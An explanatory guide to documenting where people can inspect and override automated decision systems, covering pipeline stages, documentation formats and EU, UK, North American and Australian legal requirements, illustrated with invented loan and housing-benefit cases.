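# Documenting where people can inspect and override an automated decision system

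## What an automated decision pipeline is and what its documentation records

Public bodies and companies use software to decide, or help decide, who gets a benefit, a loan or a job interview. An automated decision pipeline is all the work that people and software do for such a decision, from collecting the data to acting on the result and hearing appeals. Sometimes the software makes the decision alone, and sometimes it gives a score or recommendation to an official who decides. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) count both as automated decision-making. European data protection law applies its stricter rules only to decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect a person.

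The mixed arrangement is harder to judge from outside because an official who confirms a score may have studied the file for half an hour or only clicked a button, and the software looks the same either way. System documentation describes in writing how data, models, rules and people fit together in one particular use, so that a reader can find out who made each choice and who could have stopped it.

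### The stages of a pipeline

Cobbe and colleagues divide the pipeline into four stages (commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation), which contain twelve steps. Dividing it into nine stages separates the score, the cut-off and the human check, which matters for oversight because different people are responsible for them. An invented loan application shows what each stage involves.

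| Stage | What happens | A choice somebody makes at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Managers define the problem, assess the risks and order or buy a system | The bank wants to predict missed payments, and does not ask whether a loan would leave the customer better off |
| Data collection | Staff or suppliers gather records of past cases | The bank uses its own past borrowers, so it has no repayment data on people it turned away |
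| Preparation | Analysts clean the data, fill gaps and select the facts the model will use | An analyst replaces a missing income with the average for the postcode |
| Model building | Developers train a model on the past cases and test it | The team keeps the version with the fewest errors overall and does not compare age groups |
| Scoring | The model turns one applicant's data into a number | The bank fetches the credit file once and does not refresh it if the applicant corrects a mistake |
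| Threshold or rule | A rule turns the number into an outcome | The credit committee refuses scores below 600, accepts scores above 640 and sends the rest to a loan officer |
| Human review | A person accepts, changes or escalates the outcome | The officer sees a score of 615 and refuses |
| Action | The organisation carries the decision out | The letter gives "credit score" as the reason and leaves out the missing income |
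| Appeal | Somebody hears a complaint and may reverse the decision | A second officer will reopen the file, but only if the applicant sends new documents |

The applicant will probably hear that the computer turned her down, but the model only produced her score of 615. An analyst's guess about her income helped produce that score, a committee had decided what to do with a score of 615, and an officer refused the loan. With a different guess, she might have scored 645 and received the loan without meeting the officer.

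A pipeline can use rules written by people instead of a trained model. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of Avola, a tool that caseworkers in a Dutch municipality use to assess applications for welfare benefits. People wrote Avola's rules in advance from the text of the law, and legal experts check them. The caseworker makes the final decision. Even without training data or a learned score, somebody had to decide how to turn each legal article into a rule that a computer can apply.

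### Discretion in design and discretion in a single case

Human discretion means a choice that a person could have made differently within the rules. Discretion in design covers what to predict, which data to use and where to put the cut-off. Discretion in a single case covers whether to accept the system's output, change it or pass the file to somebody more senior. An override occurs when a person replaces the output in a particular case.

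The loan officer's refusal affects one applicant. If the committee raises its lower cut-off from 600 to 620, every applicant scoring in between loses the chance of human review, and none of them will know that the committee met.

Design choices are also easy to mistake for technical facts. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of grade point average, an imperfect measure that a developer may use to represent a student's success. Their more contentious example is a US model that predicts reoffending. Critics called it racially biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated black people as medium or high risk more than twice as often as white people. The developers replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. In practice, no model can meet both of these definitions of fairness at once. Somebody has to choose between them,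 and others can challenge that choice later only if the documentation records it and the reasons for it.

Design decisions also determine how much discretion anyone has in a single case. At the bank, loan officers see only applications that score between 600 and 640. The sentence "a loan officer reviews our decisions" is therefore true for the woman who scored 615 but not for a man who scored 590, and a description of human review that omits the routing rule will mislead him.

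### Datasheets, model cards and system documentation

A datasheet describes a dataset. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the idea from electronics, where even a resistor comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics. Their questions cover why the dataset was created, who paid for it, how it was cleaned, and whether the people in it knew about the intended use and consented to it. The analyst's guess at a missing income belongs in the datasheet. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording there why the analyst chose a particular way of filling gaps and what the filled-in values mean, so that the next user does not have to reconstruct them.

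A model card describes a trained model. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed nine headings, including intended use, performance metrics, training data and evaluation data. They asked for results broken down by group so that buyers and developers could compare candidate models on fairness as well as accuracy.

According to Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document*, a guide to documenting machine learning, system documentation covers the connections between datasets and models, the complications that may arise from those connections, and how the organisation will use the system. In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) review the proposals for such documents and suggest an overview of the system's objectives, inputs and outputs, with a diagram of how its components interact.

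Datasheets and model cards record human choices about the data and the model. Suppose the bank's supplier sells the same model to a second lender, which automatically sends a refusal letter to everyone who scores below 640. At the bank, an officer can override the score in some cases, but nobody can at the second lender. The datasheet and model card can be identical for both lenders, so only a description of the whole system will show this difference. A model card may advise that a person should check the output, but it doesn't record whether anyone at a particular lender does.

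The provider, which builds or supplies the system, can complete a datasheet and a model card before it has any customers. Only the deployer, which uses the system to make decisions, knows who reviews those decisions. According to *PASTA* (2026), a paper on checking AI systems against regulations, most regulatory audits rely on documentation as their main source of evidence, and different actors document different phases of a system's life. An auditor can therefore receive extensive documentation of the model but almost none of the human review process.

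The term "system card" can cause confusion because AI companies use it for documents about their products. *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (2025), an implementation report from Fontys ICT, describes these cards as compliance-focused summaries that mix technical specifications with safety testing and content policies. Because such a card covers the company's product, it cannot show which caseworker in which town may overturn a result.

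### Why information is missing

Cobbe and colleagues list six types of opacity, and better documents can cure only some of them:

- **Intentional opacity:** an organisation conceals details for commercial reasons.
- **Illiterate opacity:** the reader lacks the technical knowledge to follow the process.
- **Intrinsic opacity:** the model's mathematics does not match human reasoning, so even experts struggle to understand it.
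- **Strategic opacity:** somebody deliberately presents information in an inaccessible way, for instance by burying the reader in it.
- **Inadvertent opacity:** the information is just as inaccessible, but only because the writer did not consider the reader's needs.
- **Unwitting opacity:** the people who design, buy or run the system never think to record its organisational side.

Cobbe and colleagues add unwitting opacity, the kind that matters most for human oversight. At the bank, it would mean that no minutes exist of the meeting that set the cut-off at 600, though nobody meant to hide the reasons. An expert could not recover those reasons from the code, which contains only the number. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that research on explaining models has made this worse by drawing attention away from everything around the model.

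Unintentional opacity is easier to prevent than to repair. Winecoff and Bogen report that practitioners often forget what they did not write down during development, and that reconstructing it later is slow and error-prone. Partnership on AI warns that some of this information may be lost permanently.

Cobbe and colleagues expect record-keeping to also reduce intentional opacity. That is more doubtful, since an organisation can keep excellent records and refuse to show them. Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian case in which an applicant could not learn how a system had calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to a third party and intellectual property law protected it. Fuller records would not have helped the applicant without a duty to disclose them. Intrinsic opacity limits what anyone can explain about a complex model, even if it is well documented.

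### Who reads the record

Too much information can hide what matters, whether deliberately (strategic opacity) or by accident (inadvertent opacity). Cobbe and colleagues ask for information that is accurate, proportionate, comprehensible and relevant to the particular reader. Information that meets this standard for a judge may be useless to a loan officer.

Staff who use the output need to know what a score of 615 means, what the model did not take into account, and what they may do when they disagree. Writers tend to overestimate how much of this readers understand. In one study that Winecoff and Bogen reviewed, a significant proportion of non-technical practitioners who used documentation to assess a model's risks could not correctly identify the model's basic purpose.

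Auditors and regulators compare procedure with practice, so they need both the written procedure and records of what happened in individual cases. Cobbe and colleagues consider the case records essential because day-to-day work tends to drift from the official workflow.

When English judges review a decision by a public body, they mostly examine how it was made rather than whether it was right. They ask whether the proper person took the decision, whether that person considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, whether the facts were accurate, and whether there was any appearance of bias. English law also imposes no general duty to give reasons. A judge can therefore often review a decision without an account of the model's inner workings, but needs to see who selected the factors, what data went into the model and how far an official relied on its output.

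People affected by a decision mostly care about the system's purpose, the part it played and the outcome. Those who want to contest the decision also need to know where to go. Cobbe and colleagues are sceptical of plans to teach the public how models work, because these put the burden on people who often have little choice about being subject to the system. Many will need someone to act for them anyway, so de Troya and colleagues worked with municipal ombudsmen (officials who mediate between citizens and the city) and civil society organisations, who can read a technical entry on a citizen's behalf.

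### Whether documentation improves governance

Direct evidence that documentation leads to better-governed systems is limited. Winecoff and Bogen examined 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 empirical studies. The frameworks are meant to inform later users, help teams communicate, prompt ethical reflection and raise the general standard of work. Only eight of the 37 came with empirical evidence. Most authors had tested their template by filling it in themselves, which shows that a motivated expert can complete it but is little evidence that a busy team would. According to the empirical studies, one obstacle is that writing documentation rarely helps anyone's career and often benefits people other than those who write it.

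Karen Boyd's 2021 experiment with datasheets is one of the few controlled tests. As Winecoff and Bogen describe it, 23 practitioners received a scenario and a dataset, and some also received a datasheet. Those with the datasheet were more likely to notice ethical problems unprompted. The others often spotted the problems once the researcher pressed them, and both groups struggled to work out what to do next. The study is small, but it suggests that a document can help people notice a problem without helping them fix it.

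Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. About 74% had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% one on evaluation. The team then wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation and compared their downloads with those of 92 similar models. Weekly downloads rose by 29% in one batch of 16 models and by about 2% in the other 26, the same as in the comparison group. Downloads measure popularity, so even the 29% rise doesn't show that the models were well governed.

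Documents that vendors write for government buyers have similar gaps. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 vendors and public officials and scored 39 completed FactSheets, a form with 23 open questions that a coalition of US state and local governments gives to sellers of AI systems. Sixteen of the 39 earned the top score on intended use and its limits, but 22 earned the lowest score on training data, and 21 reported no performance results. One vendor wrote that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process" but didn't identify the reviewer or say whether the reviewer could change anything, so the answer is of little use to a reader interested in oversight. Kuehnert and colleagues see such an answer as a chance for the buyer to ask what the review involves, and they conclude that the forms work better as the start of a conversation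 than as an assessment.

Some authorities publish algorithm registers, which are public lists of the systems they use. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, audited two German platforms against a checklist and found that the main gaps concerned training data and risk assessment. They also review a Dutch study by Nieuwenhuizen, in which watchdogs found the published information of limited use and only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. The same study found a benefit within the authorities, because filling in an entry made civil servants consider whether a system was justified and what its legal basis was. Cath and Jansen (2021), in *Dutch Comfort*, object that Amsterdam's register covers only systems the municipality itself houses, which may exclude those of the police and the judiciary.

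In the Avola study, De Troya and colleagues tested how much an outside reader can learn from a register entry. They ran interviews, surveys and mapping workshops with eight people from the municipality, the ombudsmen's offices and civil society. The participants identified hazards that the register alone would not have revealed, including wrongly refused benefits, deteriorating performance and citizens with no way to contest a mistake. The evidence is limited to eight people and one tool. Still, the register entry was fairly complete. It already listed the datasets, the caseworker's discretion and the complaints procedure, but the participants had to work out for themselves how those parts affect one another.

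## What laws and official templates require to be written down

None of the main laws on automated decisions requires an organisation to write one document that follows a decision from data collection to appeal. Data protection law requires organisations to give information to the person affected. The European Union's AI Act requires technical files for regulators and instructions for customers, although most of those duties have not started yet. Some governments also make their own departments publish a form about each system they use. An organisation that met all of these duties would have described most of its pipeline, but across several documents written for different readers.

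A law can require an action without requiring a written record of it. For example, it can require a bank to let a loan officer overrule a score without requiring the bank to tell anyone which officer can do this or which applicants that officer sees.

### Decisions by a machine alone under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since May 2018. Its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A bank that uses a purchased model to assess its customers is normally a controller.

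Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A controller may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Article 15 requires the controller to tell a person who asks that such decision-making exists, and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. The controller normally has a month to answer.

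Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice determine how much this requires. In *SCHUFA Holding*, decided in December 2023, a German lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms, kept the weights of the different factors secret, and argued that only lenders made decisions. The Court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding about a contract. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the agency would owe the woman no explanation because it had not decided anything, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how the agency calculated the score.

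The ruling can move the legal decision to an earlier stage of the pipeline. Suppose an outside supplier calculates the scores for the invented bank, and loan officers refuse nearly everyone at the lower end of the 600 to 640 band. An officer reviewed the file of the woman who scored 615, but the supplier may still have taken an automated decision about her, depending on how heavily the officer relied on the score. Establishing this would require records of how often officers depart from the score, because the bank's procedure manual can't show it.

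*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, concerned what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because she failed an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to learn the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither an algorithm nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not understand either. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. The bank might write to the applicant that she would have scored 645 if the analyst had used her real income.

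A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. An EU applicant who, like the Australian, could not find out how a system had calculated rental subsidies would therefore at least get an independent review of the material.

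These rights weaken once a person takes part in the decision. If the loan officer really decides, Article 15 still entitles the applicant to a copy of her data, but it no longer guarantees an account of the logic. The applicant's rights therefore depend on what counts as taking part, which the GDPR does not define. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities concluded that token involvement is not enough, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. They also advised controllers to record how much and at what stage people are involved in the data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires before risky processing. This record would be a small piece of system documentation, but the controller does not have to publish it.

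### The AI Act's separate documents for providers and deployers

The AI Act treats AI systems somewhat like machinery. Providers must meet safety requirements before selling them. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include hiring, creditworthiness, education and access to public benefits. It covers systems that only advise a person as well as those that decide alone, so it includes the cases of both the woman who scored 615 and the man who scored 590.

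A provider can claim an exemption from the high-risk class for a listed system that poses no significant risk, but must document why. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines keep a system in that class, even if it has a human reviewer, when the reviewer cannot in fact overturn its output.

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the contents, including what the system optimises for, the main design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them, any trade-offs, and how the provider obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned the data. The provider must also assess which human oversight measures the system needs. The provider would therefore have to record much of the design discretion that usually goes unrecorded. The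 documentation would probably omit the bank's cut-off of 600, though, because the bank chose it and the provider may not know about it.

This file is for regulators, not the public. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can request documents through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products on sale. Small companies may use a simplified form, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the 2026 amendments extend this option to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger firms.

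The deployer receives a shorter document, the instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these must cover the system's intended purpose, expected accuracy, known risks, oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and read its logs. They must also cover performance for particular groups and specifications for the input data "when appropriate", which gives the provider some discretion.

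The oversight measures themselves come from Article 14. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things that the system's design must enable an overseer to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
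- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

The provider can build these powers into the software or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. All five apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, points out that Article 14 concerns what a person can do, while a regulator can mostly observe procedure, such as whether the company assigned and trained somebody. A file can therefore list every measure in Article 14 and still describe an override that nobody could use.

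Most of the deployer's duties concern conduct rather than documentation. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell people when it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. Public authorities must also register their use in an EU database. Article 26 does not require the deployer to record which cases reach the overseers or how often the overseers disagree with the system.

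Article 27 comes closer to system documentation. It requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a system. This applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance, so the bank would have to write an assessment. The assessment must cover the intended use, the people affected, the human oversight measures and what happens if a risk materialises, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*. The deployer sends the results to the regulator, but the woman who scored 615 would not automatically see them.

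She could use Article 86 instead. The European Commission's *Article 86* page describes a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on a system's output even if a person made them, which fills some of the gap in the GDPR. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues that the explanation must be good enough for people to challenge the decision. Article 86 does not expressly require the deployer to name the person who could have decided otherwise.

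### When the AI Act's duties start

Articles 11 to 14, 26 and 27 are not yet binding. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Legislators said the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

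A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a particular type and model before the deadline can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A private lender could therefore still be lawfully using an old scoring model with no Annex IV file well after December 2027. The original Act gave systems intended for public authorities until August 2030 at the latest to comply.

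It is unclear when the right to an explanation in Article 86 takes effect. The amended Article 113, which sets the dates, postpones sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies the Annex III uses as high-risk is in the postponed part. A deployer could argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 until December 2027, and a refused applicant could argue that it already applies.

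### The UK rules since February 2026

The United Kingdom kept a copy of the GDPR when it left the EU and has since changed it. Like the EU version, the old British Article 22 generally banned decisions by machine alone, with three exceptions (the law firm Fieldfisher reproduces the text on its *Article 22* page). The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which allow most of these decisions as long as the controller provides safeguards. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026, and Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they do not apply to earlier decisions.

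The new articles appear in the UK's edition of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", a definition that EU law lacks. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Article 22C requires the controller to give people information about significant automated decisions and to let them put their side, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome, but it does not specify what the information must contain. *Automated processing and significant decisions* (2018) sets a parallel rule for police and other law enforcement bodies, with the same test of human involvement.

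"Meaningful" is still vague. The only guidance in Article 22A is that the controller must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Under Article 22D, a minister can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying whether a particular arrangement counts as meaningful. Such regulations could change the legal status of a bank's existing review process.

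In March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on how it interprets the test for human involvement. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should assess the decision while it can still change, be able to influence the outcome, have the authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. This has to happen for every decision, so spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked cases have no human involvement. Designing the system does not count as involvement. The draft advises organisations to record how the person took part.

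The test treats the bank's two applicants differently. The bank's system automatically refused the man who scored 590, and he should get the safeguards of Article 22C. His score evaluates his personal data, so the system looks much more like the ICO's example of a lettings platform that assesses people from their payment history than its example of a shop's till that rejects a type of card the shop doesn't take. The bank might argue that its credit committee made the decision when it set the cut-off. The ICO accepts that a system can merely apply a rule that a person has already set, but the till is its example of that.

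The woman who scored 615 has a right under Article 22C to information about the decision and to a second look only if the officer's review was a formality. If the officer studied her file and had the power to approve the loan, she has neither right. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) draws attention to this gap, which remains even where AI materially influenced the result. The gap also gives organisations an awkward incentive, because good evidence of human review reduces their obligations to the person whose case they reviewed.

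Huq argues that a public official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. The argument draws on the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, in which the education secretary ordered a council to go ahead with a plan for comprehensive schools. He doubted that the council could select grammar school pupils in time without the teachers' help, but he had not found out whether it could. The House of Lords held that a decision-maker has to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

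It is uncertain whether judges would enforce this duty. Under later case law, how far to inquire is mainly the authority's decision, and a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with what it knew. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI, while Huq thinks it can work because the system's reliability becomes central once an official depends on it. Even if Huq is right, the duty does not bind banks, and it requires public bodies to inquire but not to publish what they find. It would affect documentation indirectly, because a council with no written evidence about its system's reliability would find it hard to prove that it had inquired.

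### The UK template for public bodies

British central government departments must also publish records of their algorithmic tools, using the form and guidance in the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023). The standard applies to tools that interact directly with the public or significantly influence decisions with a public effect, so it covers the partly automated decisions that Article 22C leaves out. Local councils and other public bodies may use it voluntarily. Departments publish a record when a tool enters a pilot or goes live, and the guidance recommends reviewing it every few months. A central team checks that each record is complete and readable but does not assess the tool.

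A short first tier gives the public a summary and a contact address. The second tier has five parts:

- **2.1** names the organisation, the team, the senior responsible owner and any suppliers.
- **2.2** covers the tool's scope and benefits, the process it replaced and the alternatives considered.
- **2.3** covers the decision process and human oversight.
- **2.4** covers the technical design, the models and the data.
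- **2.5** covers impact assessments and risks.

The guidance illustrates the form with a fictional council that allocates about 3,000 secondary school places a year. In the council's tool, a neural network estimates each child's travel time to school, and a second model uses those times to apply the admissions rules to all the children at once. The six fields of part 2.3 matter most for oversight, but the example's answers to them leave a parent with many questions.

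| Field | The council's answer | What a parent still cannot work out |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3.1 Process integration | The tool recommends an allocation, and the admissions team reviews it manually before telling families | Whether the team looks at every child or only at the overall pattern |
| 2.3.2 Provided information | Officers see the recommendation, the factors behind it and a map of applicants' homes | Whether officers can see how reliable a travel time estimate is |
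| 2.3.3 Human decisions and review | The team "sense checks" the allocations, schools may review theirs, a director approves the result, and officers can override it | Who may override, on what grounds, and what happens to the child who loses a place as a result |
| 2.3.4 Frequency and scale | About 3,000 decisions a year | How many officers do the checking and how long they have |
| 2.3.5 Required training | Officers learn to use the tool and troubleshoot | Whether anyone teaches them when to disagree with it |
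| 2.3.6 Appeals and review | Parents have two weeks to appeal to human officers, and will probably succeed only if the council misapplied its criteria | Whether the appeal officer can reopen a doubtful travel time |

The answers are also inconsistent about whether the tool recommends or decides, which is the most important point in law. Field 2.3.1 describes the tool's output as a recommendation, but in field 2.3.4 the automated process "makes approx. 3000 decisions". The council is probably outside Article 22C if officers examine each child's allocation, but if they glance at the whole list and the director signs it, most of the 3,000 children may have received a solely automated decision on the ICO's reading. "Sense checks" could describe either practice. The guidance still refers councils to the old Article 22.

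A simple calculation would help a reader judge which is more likely. Spending five minutes on each allocation would take 250 hours, or nearly seven working weeks for one person. Elsewhere in the record, the council expects the tool to save five employees four weeks each, or 20 working weeks in total, so checking every child's allocation properly would use about a third of the saving. That might be worthwhile, but the record has no figure for the time officers spend on checks.

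Useful information about oversight also appears outside part 2.3, the section on the decision process. According to the model section, the council counts how many allocations officers override and how many appeals succeed, though the example gives no numbers. The risk section states that families can look up their estimated travel time before they apply and query it, which may do more for a child than an appeal afterwards. Part 2.4 lists the goals the tool applies in order, such as meeting preferences and shortening journeys, but not who chose the order. It also sets a minimum score for equal treatment by sex and religion but none for disability, although the sensitive data the council holds includes disability.

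The guidance suggests about 150 words for part 2.3, depending on the tool's complexity. That averages 25 words for each of the six fields. The guidance's own example runs to about 350 words, more than twice that length. An entry of 150 words can tell readers that some human review exists, but it is too short for them to judge whether the review could change a result.

A higher limit would not solve the problem by itself, because the example uses more than twice the suggested length and still leaves out the important facts. The example's answer on human review is as vague as the American vendor's promise of a mandatory review. A more exact answer could be short. For instance, the council might write, "Two officers open the file of every child who did not get a first choice. They can change the place and must record why. Last year they changed 41 of 620." From those roughly 30 words, a parent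 can learn which cases officers review, what the officers can do and how often they change a place. The form has room for such an answer but does not require it.

### Canada, the United States and Australia

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments and covers systems that assist or replace an official. Before a system goes live, the department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire whose score places the system in one of four impact levels, and publish the results. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The questionnaire also covers, more directly than most official forms, whether people can override the system and whether the department logs each override. But the department completes the questionnaire itself, and a "yes" does not show who can override the system or how often anyone does.

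In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office gave federal agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The practices include testing, a written impact assessment, trained operators, human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive them for a particular system. Agencies publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, but the more detailed impact assessments stay largely internal.

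California's privacy regulator has written rules for businesses that use automated technology in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs or healthcare. Businesses already using such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. They will have to tell people beforehand which categories of personal information affect the output and how the business uses the output, and in many cases offer a way to opt out. The rules apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This test is much the same as the ICO's and has the same gap, because a business whose reviewers meet it does not have to give the notice.

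From 10 December 2026, a 2024 amendment to Australia's Privacy Act requires organisations covered by the Act to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their computer programs use in decisions that could significantly affect people, and what kinds of decisions those are. The duty also covers programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to a decision that a person then makes, so a program that produces a score for a loan officer would probably count. In that respect it is broader than the British and Californian rules. But a privacy policy describes the data and decisions in general terms, and the organisation does not have to identify a reviewer or explain an override.

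### Why NIST left out whole systems

A technical standard could specify what these laws leave open. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose voluntary guidance many companies follow, is preparing a proposal for an international standard on AI documentation. NIST originally considered covering datasets, models and whole systems, but in September 2025 it dropped systems from the scope in its *Extended Outline* (2025), even though contributors had shown substantial interest in them.

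NIST said that describing a system raises extra questions about its architecture, how its models interact, and its different goals and uses. It judged it too early to standardise these descriptions because researchers had studied them less and fewer organisations had tried them. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the Center, an American advocacy group, urged NIST to give clearer guidance on systems.

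*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), the full draft that followed in July, again leaves systems to future work because practices are "less mature". There is also a practical difficulty, since a model often comes with other software, such as a filter that checks its output, and NIST found no principled way to include some of these components without including them all. NIST took comments until 16 September 2026, and the next version may be the final one.

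This reasoning has some merit, although Winecoff and Bogen's review showed that the evidence behind templates for datasets and models is thin too. The decision may also prolong the problem that prompted it, since organisations have less reason to practise describing systems while no standard calls for it.

NIST's outline defines system documentation as a description of the models and all the software around them. A document could fully meet that definition and still omit the credit committee that chose 600 and the officer who refused the loan, because neither is software. The definition would cause this problem even if NIST later extended the standard.

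### Which regimes cover stages, data, people and overrides

The table compares what each regime requires an organisation to write down or disclose. "In part" means the duty covers only some cases or leaves the level of detail to the writer.

| Regime | Main reader | Stages of the pipeline | Data uses | Human roles | Override powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Affected person | In part: how the system reached the result | In part: how the controller used that person's data | No | In part: the person can request human intervention in most cases |
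| EU AI Act, provider (mostly from December 2027) | Regulators and deployers | In part: design, data, training and testing | Yes | In part: the oversight the system needs | Yes, as designed |
| EU AI Act, deployer (mostly from December 2027) | Regulators, and affected people on request | In part | In part | In part: mainly in the Article 27 assessment | In part |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Affected person | No | No set content | No | In part: the person can request human intervention |
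| UK transparency standard | Public | In part | Yes | Yes, in brief | In part: field 2.3.3 has room for them |
| Canada's directive | Public | In part | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly as yes-or-no answers |
| US federal memorandum | The agency itself | In part | In part | In part | In part |
| California's rules (existing uses from January 2027) | Affected person | No | Yes, by category | In part | In part: some businesses offer a human appeal |
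| Australia's Privacy Act (from 10 December 2026) | Public | No | Yes, by kind | No | No |
| NIST's draft (voluntary) | Public | In part: datasets and models only | In part: training and evaluation data | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |

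## Drawing the pipeline and marking each human choice

No regime requires a map of the whole pipeline, so whoever documents a system usually has to draw one from scratch. They choose which decision to document, trace one real case backwards from the letter the person received, and list each stage with its input, output, responsible role and supplier. They then mark every choice that people made or can make, and check the map with the staff who do the work.

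In this invented example, a city checks 100,000 housing-benefit claims a year. Of these, 2,000 contain a serious error, which the city defines as paying a household at least £20 a week too much or too little. A model scores every claim. A manager has set the cut-off so that the system flags 5,000 claims, and the city suspends payment on all of them. Only 1,200 of the 5,000 contain a serious error. Caseworkers see only the flagged claims, and the software pays the other 95,000 automatically.

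### Fixing the decision and tracing a case

"Whether to suspend payment on a claim" is a better label for the city's map than "error detection in housing benefit" because it names a decision rather than a purpose, and that decision has an answer for all 100,000 households. A map of "caseworker reviews" would start with the 5,000 flagged claims and omit the 800 wrong claims that nobody looks at.

Suppose a tenant gets a letter on 3 March telling her that the city has suspended her payments. The mapmaker traces the letter back one cause at a time. The benefits software printed it overnight because the claim had been flagged for scoring 83, when the cut-off is 80. The operations manager chose 80 in January because it produced about as many flags as the team could review. The score came from a supplier's model, and the model's input for the tenant's rent was blank. She had reported her rent fourteen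 months earlier, but the supplier's import tool treats any rent figure older than twelve months as missing. When an analyst puts the old figure back, her score falls to 74.

Nobody at the city chose the twelve-month rule or knew about it. Someone mapping the pipeline from the design diagram would probably have missed it too, since the diagram shows "import data" as a single box.

Financial auditors do something similar, which they call a walkthrough. *AS 2110*, a standard from the US audit regulator PCAOB, requires them to find out whether a control exists and whether the company is using it. They have to watch the control in operation or inspect documents, because asking staff is not enough. In the tenant's case, that means looking at the letter, the flag and the log entry for the cut-off, and sitting next to a caseworker who opens the file.

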